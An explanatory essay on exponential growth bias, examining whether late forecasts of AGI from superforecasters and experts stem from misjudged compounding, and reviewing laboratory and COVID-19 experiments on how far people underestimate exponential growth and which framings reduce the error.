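# Exponential growth bias and forecasts of AI progress

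## The claim that late AGI dates come from misjudging exponential growth, and how to test it

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate exponential growth when judging it by intuition, often by treating it as nearly linear. Psychologists have studied it for decades with simple number puzzles. More recently, some writers have applied the idea to forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work). Several of the quantities behind AI progress have grown exponentially for years, and these writers argue that people who expect AGI only in the distant future have failed to grasp where such growth leads.

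One well-documented set of late dates comes from superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-run political and economic questions. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster put advanced AI at 2060 and the median AI specialist put it at 2046, as Rose Hadshar reported in a write-up with the institute. The gap does not always appear. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a spring 2026 survey in which superforecasters put AGI at 2047 and experts put it at 2050, assuming it arrives this century. An explanation of the late dates has to account for both results.

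### Linear and exponential growth

A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount in each equal period, and exponentially when it grows by the same factor, so that the amount added keeps rising. In the table below, both quantities start at 100 and gain 100 in the first year.

| Year | Linear (adds 100 a year) | Exponential (doubles every year) | Gain of the exponential quantity over the year before |
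|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| 2 | 300 | 400 | 200 |
| 3 | 400 | 800 | 400 |
| 5 | 600 | 3,200 | 1,600 |
| 10 | 1,100 | 102,400 | 51,200 |

A person who extends the first year's gain in a straight line will underestimate exponential growth. If a quantity doubles every year, their forecast is correct after one year, but after ten years the quantity is about 93 times as large as they predicted.

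Two common measures of the speed of exponential growth are the growth rate, which is the percentage gained per period, and the doubling time, which is how long the quantity takes to double. At a growth rate of r per period, the doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + r) periods. *Exponentially counterintuitive* explains that something growing at x% a week doubles in roughly 72/x weeks, and that ten doublings multiply it by about a thousand. The rule of 72 is adequate for modest growth rates but fails at the speeds common in AI. For example, a quantity that doubles every seven months grows by about 228% a year, but the rule would put its doubling time at under four months.

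### The charge

In September 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic who had worked on AlphaGo and MuZero at DeepMind, published an essay, "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again". The "again" refers to early 2020. According to PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data*, he compared talk of an AI bubble to the first weeks of COVID-19, when politicians, journalists and commentators were very slow to recognize what the exponential trend in infections already made obvious.

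Another essay, *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress*, explains the comparison, crediting it to the philosopher Will MacAskill. When the virus was still mostly in Wuhan, some people extrapolated its growth and expected millions of infections worldwide, while the press reassured readers that it had infected only 300 people outside China. That number was correct but a poor guide to what would follow, because a small quantity becomes large if it keeps doubling. The essay finds the same mistake in past forecasts of solar power, and in people who reason that AI cannot be very advanced soon because it is not very advanced yet. Its evidence that AI progress is exponential includes compute and algorithmic efficiency (how little compute a given performance requires), each growing more than threefold a year, and the length of task that AI can complete, which it says doubles every seven months.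 Later measurements give a shorter doubling time.

A more guarded version of this claim also appears in the scholarly literature. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) write that people tend to predict linear change and that AI "may be another example" of humanity's failure to understand the exponential function, which the physicist Albert Bartlett called our greatest failing.

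Even writers who take exponential growth seriously can be imprecise about it. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* says that something doubling twice a year, "like maximum AI task lengths", grows by a factor of a million in a decade. That is right for twenty doublings, but the essay's own figure for the doubling time is seven months, which gives about seventeen doublings in a decade and a factor of roughly 145,000. A one-month difference in doubling time changes the result sevenfold, so two forecasters who both believe in exponential growth can still end up far apart.

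These writers accuse the press, policymakers and the general public of misjudging exponential growth. That accusation is harder to support against superforecasters, who regularly work with numbers. Even if superforecasters have the bias, specialists may have it too, so it would explain why superforecasters gave later dates than specialists in 2022 only if it were stronger in superforecasters.

### The reply

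A forecaster can calculate compounding correctly and still expect the trend to end. That expectation is a judgement about the world, and it may be a bad one, but practice with doubling times would not correct it. Forecasting researchers use the term trend damping for any forecast in which a trend continues at a falling rate, whatever the reason. The dispute over late AGI dates is largely about whether forecasters damped the trend by mistake or on purpose.

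Some of the 2022 forecasters gave reasons that suggest they chose not to extrapolate recent progress, rather than misjudging exponential growth. In the team write-ups that Hadshar quotes, one team attributed its internal disagreement to how far back each member looked. Members with short timelines projected from the impressive models of the previous year or two, while those with long timelines pointed to some 75 years of AI research, during which many optimistic predictions had not allowed for the difficulties. Another team cited experts who think deep learning has fundamental limits that more compute and data will not remove.

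People can also doubt the measurements. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, plots the models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *The latest AI scaling graph* praises some of the work behind METR's graph but dismisses a forecast that people drew from it, that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest cognitive tasks longer than an hour. A person can doubt that the graph supports such a forecast without disputing the arithmetic.

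The pandemic comparison also gives some reason to expect AI progress to slow, because infections did not keep doubling. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* concedes that the case for continued growth is weaker for AI than it was for COVID-19 and that progress may plateau. It argues only that nobody should be confident of a stall. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) goes further against this objection. It grants that all exponentials eventually flatten into S-shaped curves, but argues that they need not do so at the moment an analyst happens to be looking. Its example is a Wharton team that fitted curves to METR's data in early 2026 and forecast a flattening, but the next model released did not fit that forecast. The essay advises studying the process that generates the trend, which for an epidemic means the rate of spread, the chance of cure and the number of people still susceptible.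 AI progress has no equally obvious equivalent to the number of susceptible people, so a forecaster who expects slowing has to identify what will run out.

The reply therefore defends a late forecast only if the forecaster had worked out where the trend led and had grounds for expecting progress to fall short of it. Saying "trends don't last" afterwards doesn't defend the forecast of someone who never did that calculation.

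### Stale or thin information

A third possibility is that forecasters did not know how fast the relevant quantities were growing. Generalists answer questions on dozens of subjects, and AI moved quickly in 2022. The tournament's forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. In January 2023, Samotsvety, a separate team of forecasters, gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030. The superforecasters' last recorded figure, on a related but differently defined question, was 1%. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* guessed that Samotsvety had spent longer on the subject and had deeper technical expertise.

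Some evidence counts against this explanation. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), specialists and superforecasters had four months and a financial incentive to share their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much. This result concerns the probability of catastrophe more than the date of AGI, but if superforecasters had merely lacked facts, the specialists should have supplied some in that time. The team write-ups also mention Gato, Stable Diffusion and the rumoured GPT-4, so at least a few participants were following AI news.

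However, the two sides may not have shared much of the information available to them. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, former participants recalled hastily written notes, teammates who were mostly anonymous usernames, and feedback that took more than a week to arrive. Commenters also put the dropout rate at 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters.

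### The two panels

The 2022 tournament, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), ran from June to October. Bridget Williams, writing with the institute, says 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part, while Hadshar's posts reverse the numbers. Williams's count must be right, because a table in Hadshar's post on AI risk records forecasts from 88 superforecasters.

The institute worked with Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company, to recruit superforecasters who had either earned the label in earlier research or performed at the top of the company's later short-run tournaments. It found the experts through advertising and outreach to academic departments, research labs and organisations working on existential risk. Partly because of this last channel, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about advanced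 AI is common in that movement. Only some of the 80 experts specialised in AI, and the 2046 date is based on forecasts from nine of them.

Participants first forecast alone and then joined teams, which discussed the questions and wrote up the strongest arguments for their median forecast and for higher and lower ones. Good written reasons could win prizes. Paying for accuracy was harder, since nobody can check a forecast for 2060 until decades later. For forecasts about years after 2030, the institute used reciprocal scoring, in which each person gave a forecast, predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and earned a reward for predicting them well. Superforecasters did better at this, but only because they were better at predicting one another. Hadshar notes that they are a small social group who have discussed forecasts together a lot. The people who gave late dates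 therefore had strong incentives to think hard, but lacked the prompt feedback on which superforecasters built their reputation.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a repeated survey that the same institute began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three monthly rounds: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The researchers chose the kinds of expert policymakers would be most inclined to consult. The survey also includes 60 superforecasters, mostly from the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, and 1,400 members of the public.

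Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and superforecasters receive $1,000. Both can also win prizes for good written reasons and for accuracy. The accuracy prizes use proper scoring rules, which give people their best expected score when they report what they believe. Each question comes with background and, where possible, past values of the quantity. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on a survey, about twice as long as the median expert.

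LEAP surveyed a different group of experts from the XPT, selected them differently, and defined advanced AI differently, which may partly explain why the gap closed between 2022 and 2026. There is some sign that opinions also changed, though. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's members in mid-2025 and again nine months later how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a ten-level scale of technologies. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 of a level and the experts' by 0.20. Better information would produce that pattern, but so would exponential growth bias, because people who keep projecting in a straight line have to keep revising upwards.

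### Four tests

All three explanations predict late dates, so the dates alone cannot distinguish between them. Evidence about how forecasters arrived at their dates is more useful, and there are four questions to ask about it.

One test is to check whether forecasters' written reasons show that they calculated the compounding. Both panels collected such reasons, and LEAP's first three rounds produced 1.7 million words of them. A forecaster who calculates where a trend leads and then explains why progress will fall short has deliberately discounted the trend. One who mentions "rapid progress" and then gives a distant date without a calculation may have the bias, or may have done the calculation without writing it down. A missing calculation is also weak evidence because, as Williams cautions, XPT forecasters contributed to the team write-ups to varying degrees and the write-ups do not capture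 all of their reasoning.

One test is to calculate the growth rate that a forecast implies. An AGI date contains no growth rate, so the test needs forecasts of something measurable, such as the compute used to train the largest model. If the quantity is S today and the forecaster expects F in n years, the implied annual growth rate is (F/S)^(1/n) − 1. For the doubling quantity in the table, a forecast of 1,100 in year ten implies growth of 27% a year and matches a straight-line extrapolation. A forecast of 10,000 implies 58% a year, or a doubling time of about 18 months, compared with 12 in the past trend. That is still about a tenth of what the quantity will reach if the trend holds, but it is far above the linear forecast. The calculation shows how far the implied growth falls below the past trend, but not whether the forecaster expects growth to slow or compounds badly.

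A forecaster with a general bias in handling exponentials should underestimate growth in other fields as well as in AI. The XPT allows a comparison because its participants also forecast climate technology. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, they underestimated AI progress but overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. A general tendency to underestimate exponential growth would not by itself produce both errors. However, the climate technologies barely grew, so overestimating them shows optimism about those technologies and is poor evidence of how the same person forecasts a quantity that does compound.

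The most direct of the four tests is to check whether forecasts change when the question takes a form known to reduce the bias. Laboratory studies have found that the size of the error depends on how the experimenter presents the growth, for instance as a percentage or as a doubling time. A forecaster who has already done the arithmetic should give the same AGI date either way. If the date moves earlier when the question states a doubling time, the bias was probably at work, since the forecaster's knowledge and opinions stay the same while the presentation varies. Both versions must contain the same facts, because a question that also reveals how fast compute has been growing might shift the date just by informing people. LEAP shows its panellists past values, which is useful to them, but it means that a change in their forecasts could reflect either a corrected bias or a newly learned fact.

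## How far people underestimate exponential growth in the laboratory

In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published what appears to be the first experiment on exponential growth bias. They showed people five yearly values of a pollution index, 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to estimate by intuition its value five years after the last one. The series is y = e^x, rounded, so each value is roughly 2.7 times the one before. At that rate, the index would pass 22,000 in those five years. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of the participants gave less than half of the correct value and two-thirds gave less than a tenth.

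Someone who adds the last year's gain of 93 five more times reaches 613, about one thirty-sixth of the correct value. An answer of 2,000 assumes considerable acceleration but is also less than a tenth of the correct value. People's answers were far too low, but we can't tell from these percentages alone whether they assumed a constant yearly gain or one that grew too slowly.

### The perceived-growth exponent

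Wagenaar and Sagaria summarised the answers with a formula. Let y₀ be the last value in the series, b the true exponent per year and x the number of years ahead. The correct continuation is y₀ · exp(b·x), and their model of what people answer is:

estimate = y₀ · α · exp(β·b·x)

The perceived-growth exponent, β, is the share of the true exponent that a person's estimate reflects, so β = 1 means the person takes in all of the growth. The other parameter, α, is a multiplier that does not depend on the growth rate. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more*, Wagenaar and Timmers call α the willingness to produce large numbers and report that β was typically below 0.2 in the 1975 experiments.

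For the pollution index, b is 1 and x is 5. With β = 0.2 and α = 1, the estimate is 148 · exp(0.2 × 1 × 5), or 148 × 2.7, which is about 400. A person with a β of 0.2 expects five years to produce the growth that actually occurs in one. If the same person feels that the answer should be large, and so has an α of 5, the estimate rises to about 2,000 but is no more sensitive to the growth rate.

In another condition, Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to estimate the value for each year instead of only the final one. People applied the same multiplier at every step, but it was too small. The two psychologists took this as evidence that people understand that the growth is multiplicative but underestimate the multiplier. Others disputed that interpretation, as described below.

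### What changes the size of the error

If people underestimate growth because rising series reach numbers nobody has a feel for, then inverting the series should help. Many growing quantities have a natural inverse. For example, population growth is also a fall in the land available per person, and inflation is a fall in how much petrol a dollar buys. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 Utrecht students falling series of this kind. The inverse of an index like the pollution index runs 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097, 403, and the correct answer five years later is 3. The students had 30 seconds for each problem and were told to use intuition rather than formal rules.

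Students who saw falling numbers did much better than people who saw rising ones. Their median β was between 0.54 and 0.65, depending on the size of the starting numbers, and the best quarter predicted about as well as the formula. The weakest quarter stayed between 0.2 and 0.3, hardly better than people who saw rising numbers. Timmers and Wagenaar attribute the improvement to the narrower range of possible answers. A falling series cannot go below zero and has already made most of its decline, so even a rough guess is close to the correct answer, while a rising series still has most of its growth to come.

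In half of the experiment, students instead had to say when the series would reach a certain level. The correct year was always 1980. Even the students at the 75th percentile, who answered later than most, said 1980 or 1982. Of all the tasks in the early experiments, this one is the most like that of AI forecasters, who also have to name a year. But these students saw only falling series, so the result doesn't show that people are good at naming years in general.

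The advantage also appeared with graphs, but it was weaker. Timmers and Wagenaar showed 27 students pairs of curves, one rising and one falling, drawn so that both would cross the edge of the figure at the same point. In 67% of the judgements, the students thought the falling curve would reach the edge first. People had already done worse with graphs than with numbers in the 1975 experiments, where most people's β was about 0.20 when they read numbers and only 0.04 when they read graphs.

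More data did not help either, though extra points should help someone trying to fit a curve. In 1978 Wagenaar and Timmers gave 128 psychology students at Leiden the same stretch of growth sampled at three, five or seven points. The students who saw three points gave the highest and therefore the best estimates, about three times those of the students who saw seven. At the slowest of the four growth rates, the true continuation was about 8,100, and the fitted equations put a typical answer at about 780 with three points, 440 with five and 320 with seven. The fitted values of β were all close to zero, so the students with three points had not noticed the growth any better, and the bigger jumps between the numbers had just made them more willing to give a large estimate.

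In their 1979 experiments, the same two psychologists used a pond filling with duckweed to test whether people would do better without numbers. They did not. According to *Underestimation of money growth and pensions* (McGowan, Lunn and Robertson, 2019), people underestimated fast growth in this form too, as did trained professionals and students who had learned about the error.

People who have experienced fast growth seem to underestimate it somewhat less. In 1983 Gideon Keren asked Canadians, who had known only low inflation, and Israelis, who had lived through high inflation, to predict prices. One Canadian group was told that an item had cost $0.61, $1.04, $1.76 and $3.00 in the last four years, that inflation had been 70% a year, and that it would stay at that rate for another 13 years. The correct answer is $2,971, but the group's median answer was $20.70, according to Jones (1984),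 in *Perception of inflation*. The Israelis' predictions were also too low, but by less. Keren (1984), in *Do not inflate exponentially the evidence for the polynomial model*, notes that their values of β were more realistic, although still too low.

### Was there a correct answer?

The title of Keren's note refers to an argument with Gregory Jones, a psychologist at Bristol, over what the earlier experiments had measured. Five numbers can continue in any number of ways, and Wagenaar and his colleagues did not say what rule had produced theirs. Jones therefore held that the exponential continuation was no more correct than the subjects' answers. A person who continued 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 along a gentler curve may have assumed a different rule from the experimenters without making a mistake.

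This is a fair objection to the 1975 to 1978 experiments. As Jones acknowledges, it does not apply to Keren's, because Keren stated the inflation rate and told people to assume it would hold. Their estimates were still off by a factor of more than 140. Later researchers have mostly stated the rate too, and people still underestimate the growth. For instance, Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, found that most subjects given the daily growth rate of an epidemic underestimated its growth.

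In a 2022 critique of the 1975 study, Hamann also objects that Wagenaar and Sagaria miscalculated the correct answer. They used 25,000, but the function gives 22,026, the figure that Timmers and Wagenaar used two years later. Someone who worked carefully from the rounded numbers would get an even lower figure, about 19,000 using the average growth factor or about 21,000 using the last one.

The slip is unlikely to change the overall result. Using the correct target lowers the threshold for "below half" from 12,500 to about 11,000, and the threshold for "below a tenth" from 2,500 to about 2,200. A few answers may have fallen between the old and new thresholds, so the exact percentages aren't reliable. But the overall result would disappear only if most participants had given answers within those narrow ranges.

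The study is therefore weak evidence on its own. It had an unstated rule and a wrong target, and Wagenaar's group tended to test students, under time pressure and with no reward for accuracy. The case for the bias now rests on later experiments that fixed these problems one by one. They all found an error in the same direction, but its size varies greatly with the speed of growth and the people tested.

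### Four models and one price

Psychologists and economists have proposed several accounts of what people do when they underestimate exponential growth. These accounts differ in how they imply the shortfall grows.

Jones thought that people continue an accelerating series along the simplest accelerating curve, a quadratic, in which the yearly gain rises by a constant amount, rather than compounding at all. Keren replied that the data could not distinguish this from the Wagenaar–Sagaria model and that different experiments were needed. More recent work gives Jones some support. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (2022), Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. Participants had little trouble with straight lines but sometimes read noisy exponential data as quadratic. Those who knew more mathematics made smaller errors.

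Economists first studied the bias in debt and savings. Stango and Zinman (2009) adapted the Wagenaar–Sagaria model to loans, and linked errors on an interest-rate question in two American household surveys to more short-term borrowing and less saving. According to Levy and Tasoff's *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, the general version of Stango and Zinman's model requires only that perceived growth be accurate when the bias is zero, fall as the bias rises, and meet a few similar conditions. A simple function that meets these conditions is (1 + i)^((1 − θ)t), where i is the interest rate, t the number of periods and θ the bias. This is the Wagenaar–Sagaria model with α set to 1 and β equal to 1 − θ.

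Levy and Tasoff objected that such a model has people making a mistake even after a single period, before any interest has compounded. About three-quarters of their own subjects correctly said that $100 growing at 4% would be worth $104 after one period. So they proposed a mixture. With accuracy a, a person perceives $1 as growing over T periods to:

(1 + a·i)^T + (1 − a)·i·T

In this formula, a share a of the interest compounds and the rest earns no further interest. When a = 1, people perceive the growth correctly, and when a = 0, they perceive simple interest, which grows in a straight line. After one period, the formula gives 1 + i for any value of a.

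Keren's price problem shows how far apart these accounts are. The price starts at $3.00 and rises by 70% a year.

| How a person projects the price | After 1 year | After 13 years |
|---|---|---|
| Correct compounding | $5.10 | $2,971 |
| Straight line, adding last year's rise of $1.24 each year | $4.24 | $19.12 |
| Wagenaar–Sagaria model, α = 1 and β = 0.2 | $3.34 | $11.92 |
| Wagenaar–Sagaria model, Keren's fitted values (α = 1.91, β = 0.19) | $6.33 | $20.80 |
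| Quadratic curve through the four prices | $4.59 | $55.40 |
| Reduced exponent (Stango–Zinman type), θ = 0.5 | $3.91 | $94 |
| Linear–exponential mixture, a = 0.53 | $5.10 | $194 |
| Linear–exponential mixture, a = 0 | $5.10 | $30.30 |
| Median answer of Keren's Canadian subjects | – | $20.70 |

The fitted model in the fourth row matches the observed median because Keren chose its parameters to do so, but those parameters make its price after one year too high. The mixture gets the first year right, but it cannot go below $30.30 for any a between 0 and 1. The typical Canadian gave a lower answer than that, which is worse than ignoring compounding altogether. The straight line in the second row comes close to their answer, so perhaps they looked at the dollar increases in the past prices and paid little attention to the 70%. That would fit a suggestion by Timmers and Wagenaar that people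 judge growth from the differences between successive numbers.

The models also don't fully explain how people estimate falling quantities. A person who extrapolates linearly should underestimate the future value of a shrinking asset, because losing a constant amount reduces it faster than losing a constant percentage. Levy and Tasoff observed this on questions with negative interest rates, where twice as many people guessed too low as too high. But among the Utrecht students who saw falling series, the median student's fitted answers were too high for all but the slowest declines. One difference is that the Americans in Levy and Tasoff's study were given an interest rate, while the students saw only a row of numbers.

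No single formula describes everyone. β is still a convenient measure of how low an estimate was, because anyone can calculate it from a projection and the true growth rate. But β alone is not enough to tell whether the person drew a straight line, fitted a quadratic or picked a number that felt big enough.

### Who makes the error

Wagenaar's students had half a minute or less to answer and could not calculate. Levy and Tasoff removed both constraints. They recruited 569 people from a representative panel of American households, gave them a week to answer questions online, and paid up to $0.80 per answer, depending on accuracy. A typical question asked how much a $100 asset would be worth after 20 periods if it grew 10% per period. Participants were free to use a spreadsheet or ask a friend.

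A third of the participants had an accuracy of zero, meaning that they treated compound interest as simple interest. Only 4% were fully accurate, and the median accuracy was 0.53. Accuracy had no correlation with education, age or sex. Of the control participants who scored zero on the first set of questions, 62% scored zero again on another set, so their errors were not just momentary carelessness. A graph showing how $100 would grow at the relevant interest rate made no difference. The 6% who reported using an online calculator had a median of 0.96, although they may have been better at such problems to begin with.

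The size of a person's error depends heavily on the speed of growth. At 5% interest for 20 periods, even someone with no grasp of compounding underestimates the final value by only 25%, and someone with an accuracy of 0.9 by 5%. At 1% a day for a year, the person with 0.9 is 30% too low. A quantity that doubles every year for ten years, which is closer to the pace of the AI trends, grows 1,024-fold. In the mixture model, someone with an accuracy of 0.9 would estimate about 614-fold growth, and the median American, with an accuracy of 0.53, about 75-fold. Someone who has done well enough with savings accounts and mortgages could still be badly wrong about growth this fast, and would have had little warning.

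The results for experts are mixed. McGowan and colleagues put a savings question to 77 members of the Irish public who had volunteered for a television programme about money, and a similar one to 39 people at an economics and psychology conference, nearly all academic researchers. The public's median answer for €1,000 left for five years at 5% was €1,250, exactly what simple interest would give. Over 20 years, the median was 84% of the correct amount. McGowan and colleagues describe this as linear too, but simple interest would give 75%, so the typical person allowed for some compounding.

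The academics had 30 seconds and no calculator to estimate what €1,000 would become after 30 years at 5% interest. The correct answer is €4,322 and their median answer was €4,500, so as a group they showed almost no bias. But individual answers varied widely. A quarter of the academics gave less than 58% of the correct amount, and another quarter gave more than 3.9 times the correct amount. McGowan and colleagues infer that many knew they had to adjust for compounding but could do it only very roughly.

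That result is hard to reconcile with trained professionals' failure on the duckweed problem unless the speed of growth explains the difference. Money growing at 5% a year increases about fourfold in thirty years, and economists routinely work with rates like that. The duckweed in the experiments grew much faster. Familiar shortcuts may also help. McGowan and colleagues cite work by Eisenstein and Hoch, who found that experts often used the rule of 72 and that teaching it to novices helped more of them answer a savings question correctly.

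Superforecasters are probably more like the academics than like the television audience, but none of these experiments tested them. The academics' results are also a reason to be cautious about the median of a small expert group, which may be accurate by luck, or because errors in both directions cancel, even when most of the individual answers are poor.

### Confidence and calculators

A calculator solves these problems in seconds, so the bias should do little harm to people who know that they need one. *Exponential-Growth Bias and Overconfidence* (Levy and Tasoff, 2016) tested whether people know this in a laboratory experiment. 96 students answered 32 questions about growing assets without calculators or phones. A perfect answer to the question chosen for payment was worth $25. Before answering for money, the students stated how much they would pay to see the correct answer.

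Those who had no help earned $11.33 on average, so the correct answer was worth at least $13.67 to them. The average offer for it was $5.70. By this measure, 86% of the students overestimated their ability, and the least accurate tended to overestimate it most. This overconfidence would probably make any remedy that people have to ask for less effective.

Some of the students received a spreadsheet, which did not significantly improve their performance, although they had been willing to pay $4.59 for it on average. It must have failed because many of them did not know what to type in. Some questions were straightforward, but others involved regular deposits or interest rates that alternated between periods, and the hard part of those was setting up the calculation.

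Cordes, Foltice and Langer tried to separate arithmetic errors from conceptual ones in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (2019). Business students who knew a good deal about finance answered 14 household finance questions without any aid, then answered them again with a pocket calculator. Any error that disappeared with the calculator was arithmetic, and the rest was conceptual. The questions ranged from the future value of one investment to savings plans with many deposits, each growing for a different length of time.

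The students were far too confident that their unaided answers fell within 10% of the truth. They also offered too much for the calculator on average, and their offers had little to do with how much it would help on the question at hand. They wanted it most when a question felt hard, but often that was because they did not know the formula, in which case the calculator was of little use. Cordes and colleagues thus found that people overvalued a tool, whereas Levy and Tasoff's students had undervalued the answer itself. Both groups poorly understood the source of their mistakes.

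A forecaster's access to a calculator is weak evidence that a projection is correct, because the forecaster still has to suspect that intuition is unreliable and set up the right calculation. Projecting one quantity with one doubling time is as easy as the simplest of these finance questions, while combining several trends that grow at different rates is more like the hard ones.

### What the subjects did not have to decide

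In all of these tasks, the experimenter specified that the trend would continue. Timmers and Wagenaar asked for a prediction "if nothing will stop this decreasing trend". A year later the wording was "provided that the process goes on uninhibited". Keren told people to assume the same inflation for 13 years, and the Irish savers had a guaranteed 5% with no fees or tricks. When the rate is fixed like this, an answer that is far too low is a mistake, whatever the reasoning behind it.

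Outside the laboratory, forecasters have to judge how long the growth will last. Those who expect it to stop will forecast low numbers for a reason that none of the experiments allowed for.

Like the growth rate implied by a forecast, β does not separate poor compounding from a judgement about how long growth will last. Suppose a quantity stands at 100 and has been doubling every year, and two people forecast its value in ten years. One has a β of 0.2, expects the doubling to continue, and guesses 400. The other correctly calculates that ten doublings would give 102,400, but expects growth to stop after two years and so also says 400. Both forecasts imply a β of 0.2.

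## What the COVID-19 experiments showed about the error and its remedies

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, cases in the United States doubled about every three days, and the news reported the counts daily. Researchers could therefore test people on exponential growth they were living through, and several teams tried ways of reducing the error. By February 2022, Berg, Lungu and colleagues (2022) had found 11 suitable studies for their systematic review, *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, but judged them too varied to combine statistically, so there is no pooled figure for the size of the bias or the benefit of any remedy.

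### Guessing case counts

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online experiments with Americans in the second half of March 2020. In the first, participants guessed the total number of US cases on each of the previous five days, 17 to 21 March. Their average answers rose in nearly a straight line. They put the count too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did.

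This experiment tested memory as well as the understanding of growth. Lammers and colleagues did not tell participants how fast cases had risen, so someone who understood exponential growth but only vaguely remembered the recent counts might also have described the rise as slow and steady. Still, a person who remembers fast growth that way has a poor basis for projecting it.

In the second experiment, half of the participants first read a three-sentence warning. It explained that many people forget that the virus spreads faster each day and wrongly imagine a steady pace, when US cases were doubling every three days. All participants then estimated the case counts for 17 to 23 March. The warning made people's estimates curve upwards more, although they were still too low, and it increased support for social distancing. However, the warning also included the doubling time, which the other group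 did not have. Some participants may have corrected a mistake in their reasoning, while others may only have learned a useful number.

The third experiment avoided this problem by giving everyone the current count and the three-day doubling time, then asking them to estimate the number of cases 15 days ahead. Half gave the final figure straight away. The other half first estimated cases on four intermediate dates, three days apart, so that each step covered one doubling. The second group's final estimates were 173% higher. This group also gave more support to social distancing and a lockdown, and a statistical analysis linked that support to the higher estimates. Both groups had the same facts, so many people who knew the doubling time evidently did not apply it five times.

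Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, repeated the third experiment with 124 German students in November 2020. They expected a smaller bias because most of the students had recently taken mathematics at school and had heard politicians talk about exponential growth for months. The students read that the United States had about 25,000 cases on 22 March and 50,000 on 25 March, then estimated the number of cases on 9 April without a calculator. Five more doublings would give 1.6 million. The students did about as badly as the Americans, so repeatedly hearing the phrase "exponential growth" had not taught them what it implied.

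Half of the German students received advice to double the number every three days and had space to write down the intermediate results. Their average estimate was 142% higher than that of the other half. But the advice also gave them the doubling time, which the other half had to work out from the two dates.

Jäckle and Ettensperger also found that many American participants had given implausibly high numbers at the first intermediate step, and that the spread of answers did not widen with time as it should have. They suspect that 10–15% of the respondents, whom Lammers and colleagues had recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for paid tasks, had answered carelessly. Careless answers tended to be too high, which would make the remedy look more effective than it was. The German study did not have this pattern, and its benefit was only slightly smaller. So working in steps probably does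 help, but neither study's percentage is a precise measure of how much.

The effect on opinions was less consistent. The German students who had received help rated restrictions on social contact about 0.8 points higher on a ten-point scale. They did not differ significantly from the others in their views on closing restaurants, requiring masks or teaching partly online.

### Growth rates and doubling times

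The most informative experiment for anyone who publishes a trend took place in Switzerland on 25 and 26 March 2020. Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele tested 459 university students from outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The students read about a country with 974 cases of an infectious disease. Some were told that cases were growing by 26% a day, and others that cases were doubling every three days, which is the same rate. A slower version used 9% a day or a doubling time of eight days. Schonger and Sele asked for intuitive answers without a calculator and paid everyone a flat fee.

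About half of the students estimated the number of cases after 30 days, and *Intuition and exponential growth* reports their answers. The rest estimated how long it would take to reach one million cases. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) compares the two groups. In the table, "biased" means that a student underestimated the growth or the benefit of slowing it.

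| Question | Correct answer | Median, daily rate given | Biased | Median, doubling time given | Biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days, slow growth | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 65% | 15,000 | 41% |
| Cases after 30 days, fast growth | about 1 million | 15,000 | 90% | 256,000 | 67% |
| Cases avoided by slowing the growth | about 985,000 | 8,600 | 94% | 82,000 | 87% |
| Days to 1 million cases, slow growth | 80 | 90 | 54% | 80 | 28% |
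| Days to 1 million cases, fast growth | 30 | 30 | 42% | 30 | 21% |
| Days gained by slowing the growth | 50 | 60 | 44% | 50 | 36% |

Students' estimates were much more accurate when they were given the doubling time instead of the daily growth rate. For fast growth, the median answer corresponds to a perceived-growth exponent (β) of about 0.39 with the daily rate and 0.80 with the doubling time. But even with the doubling time, the median was only about a quarter of the correct number.

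One possible reason is that students doubled in their heads and lost count. Rounding 974 up to 1,000 and doubling it eight times gives exactly 256,000, but 30 days contain ten doublings. In the slow version, 30 days contain just under four doublings, so a student who rounded this to four would get nearly 16,000, slightly more than the correct answer. This may be why only 41% guessed too low. People given a daily rate of 26% can't use this shortcut unless they know how to convert it to a doubling time.

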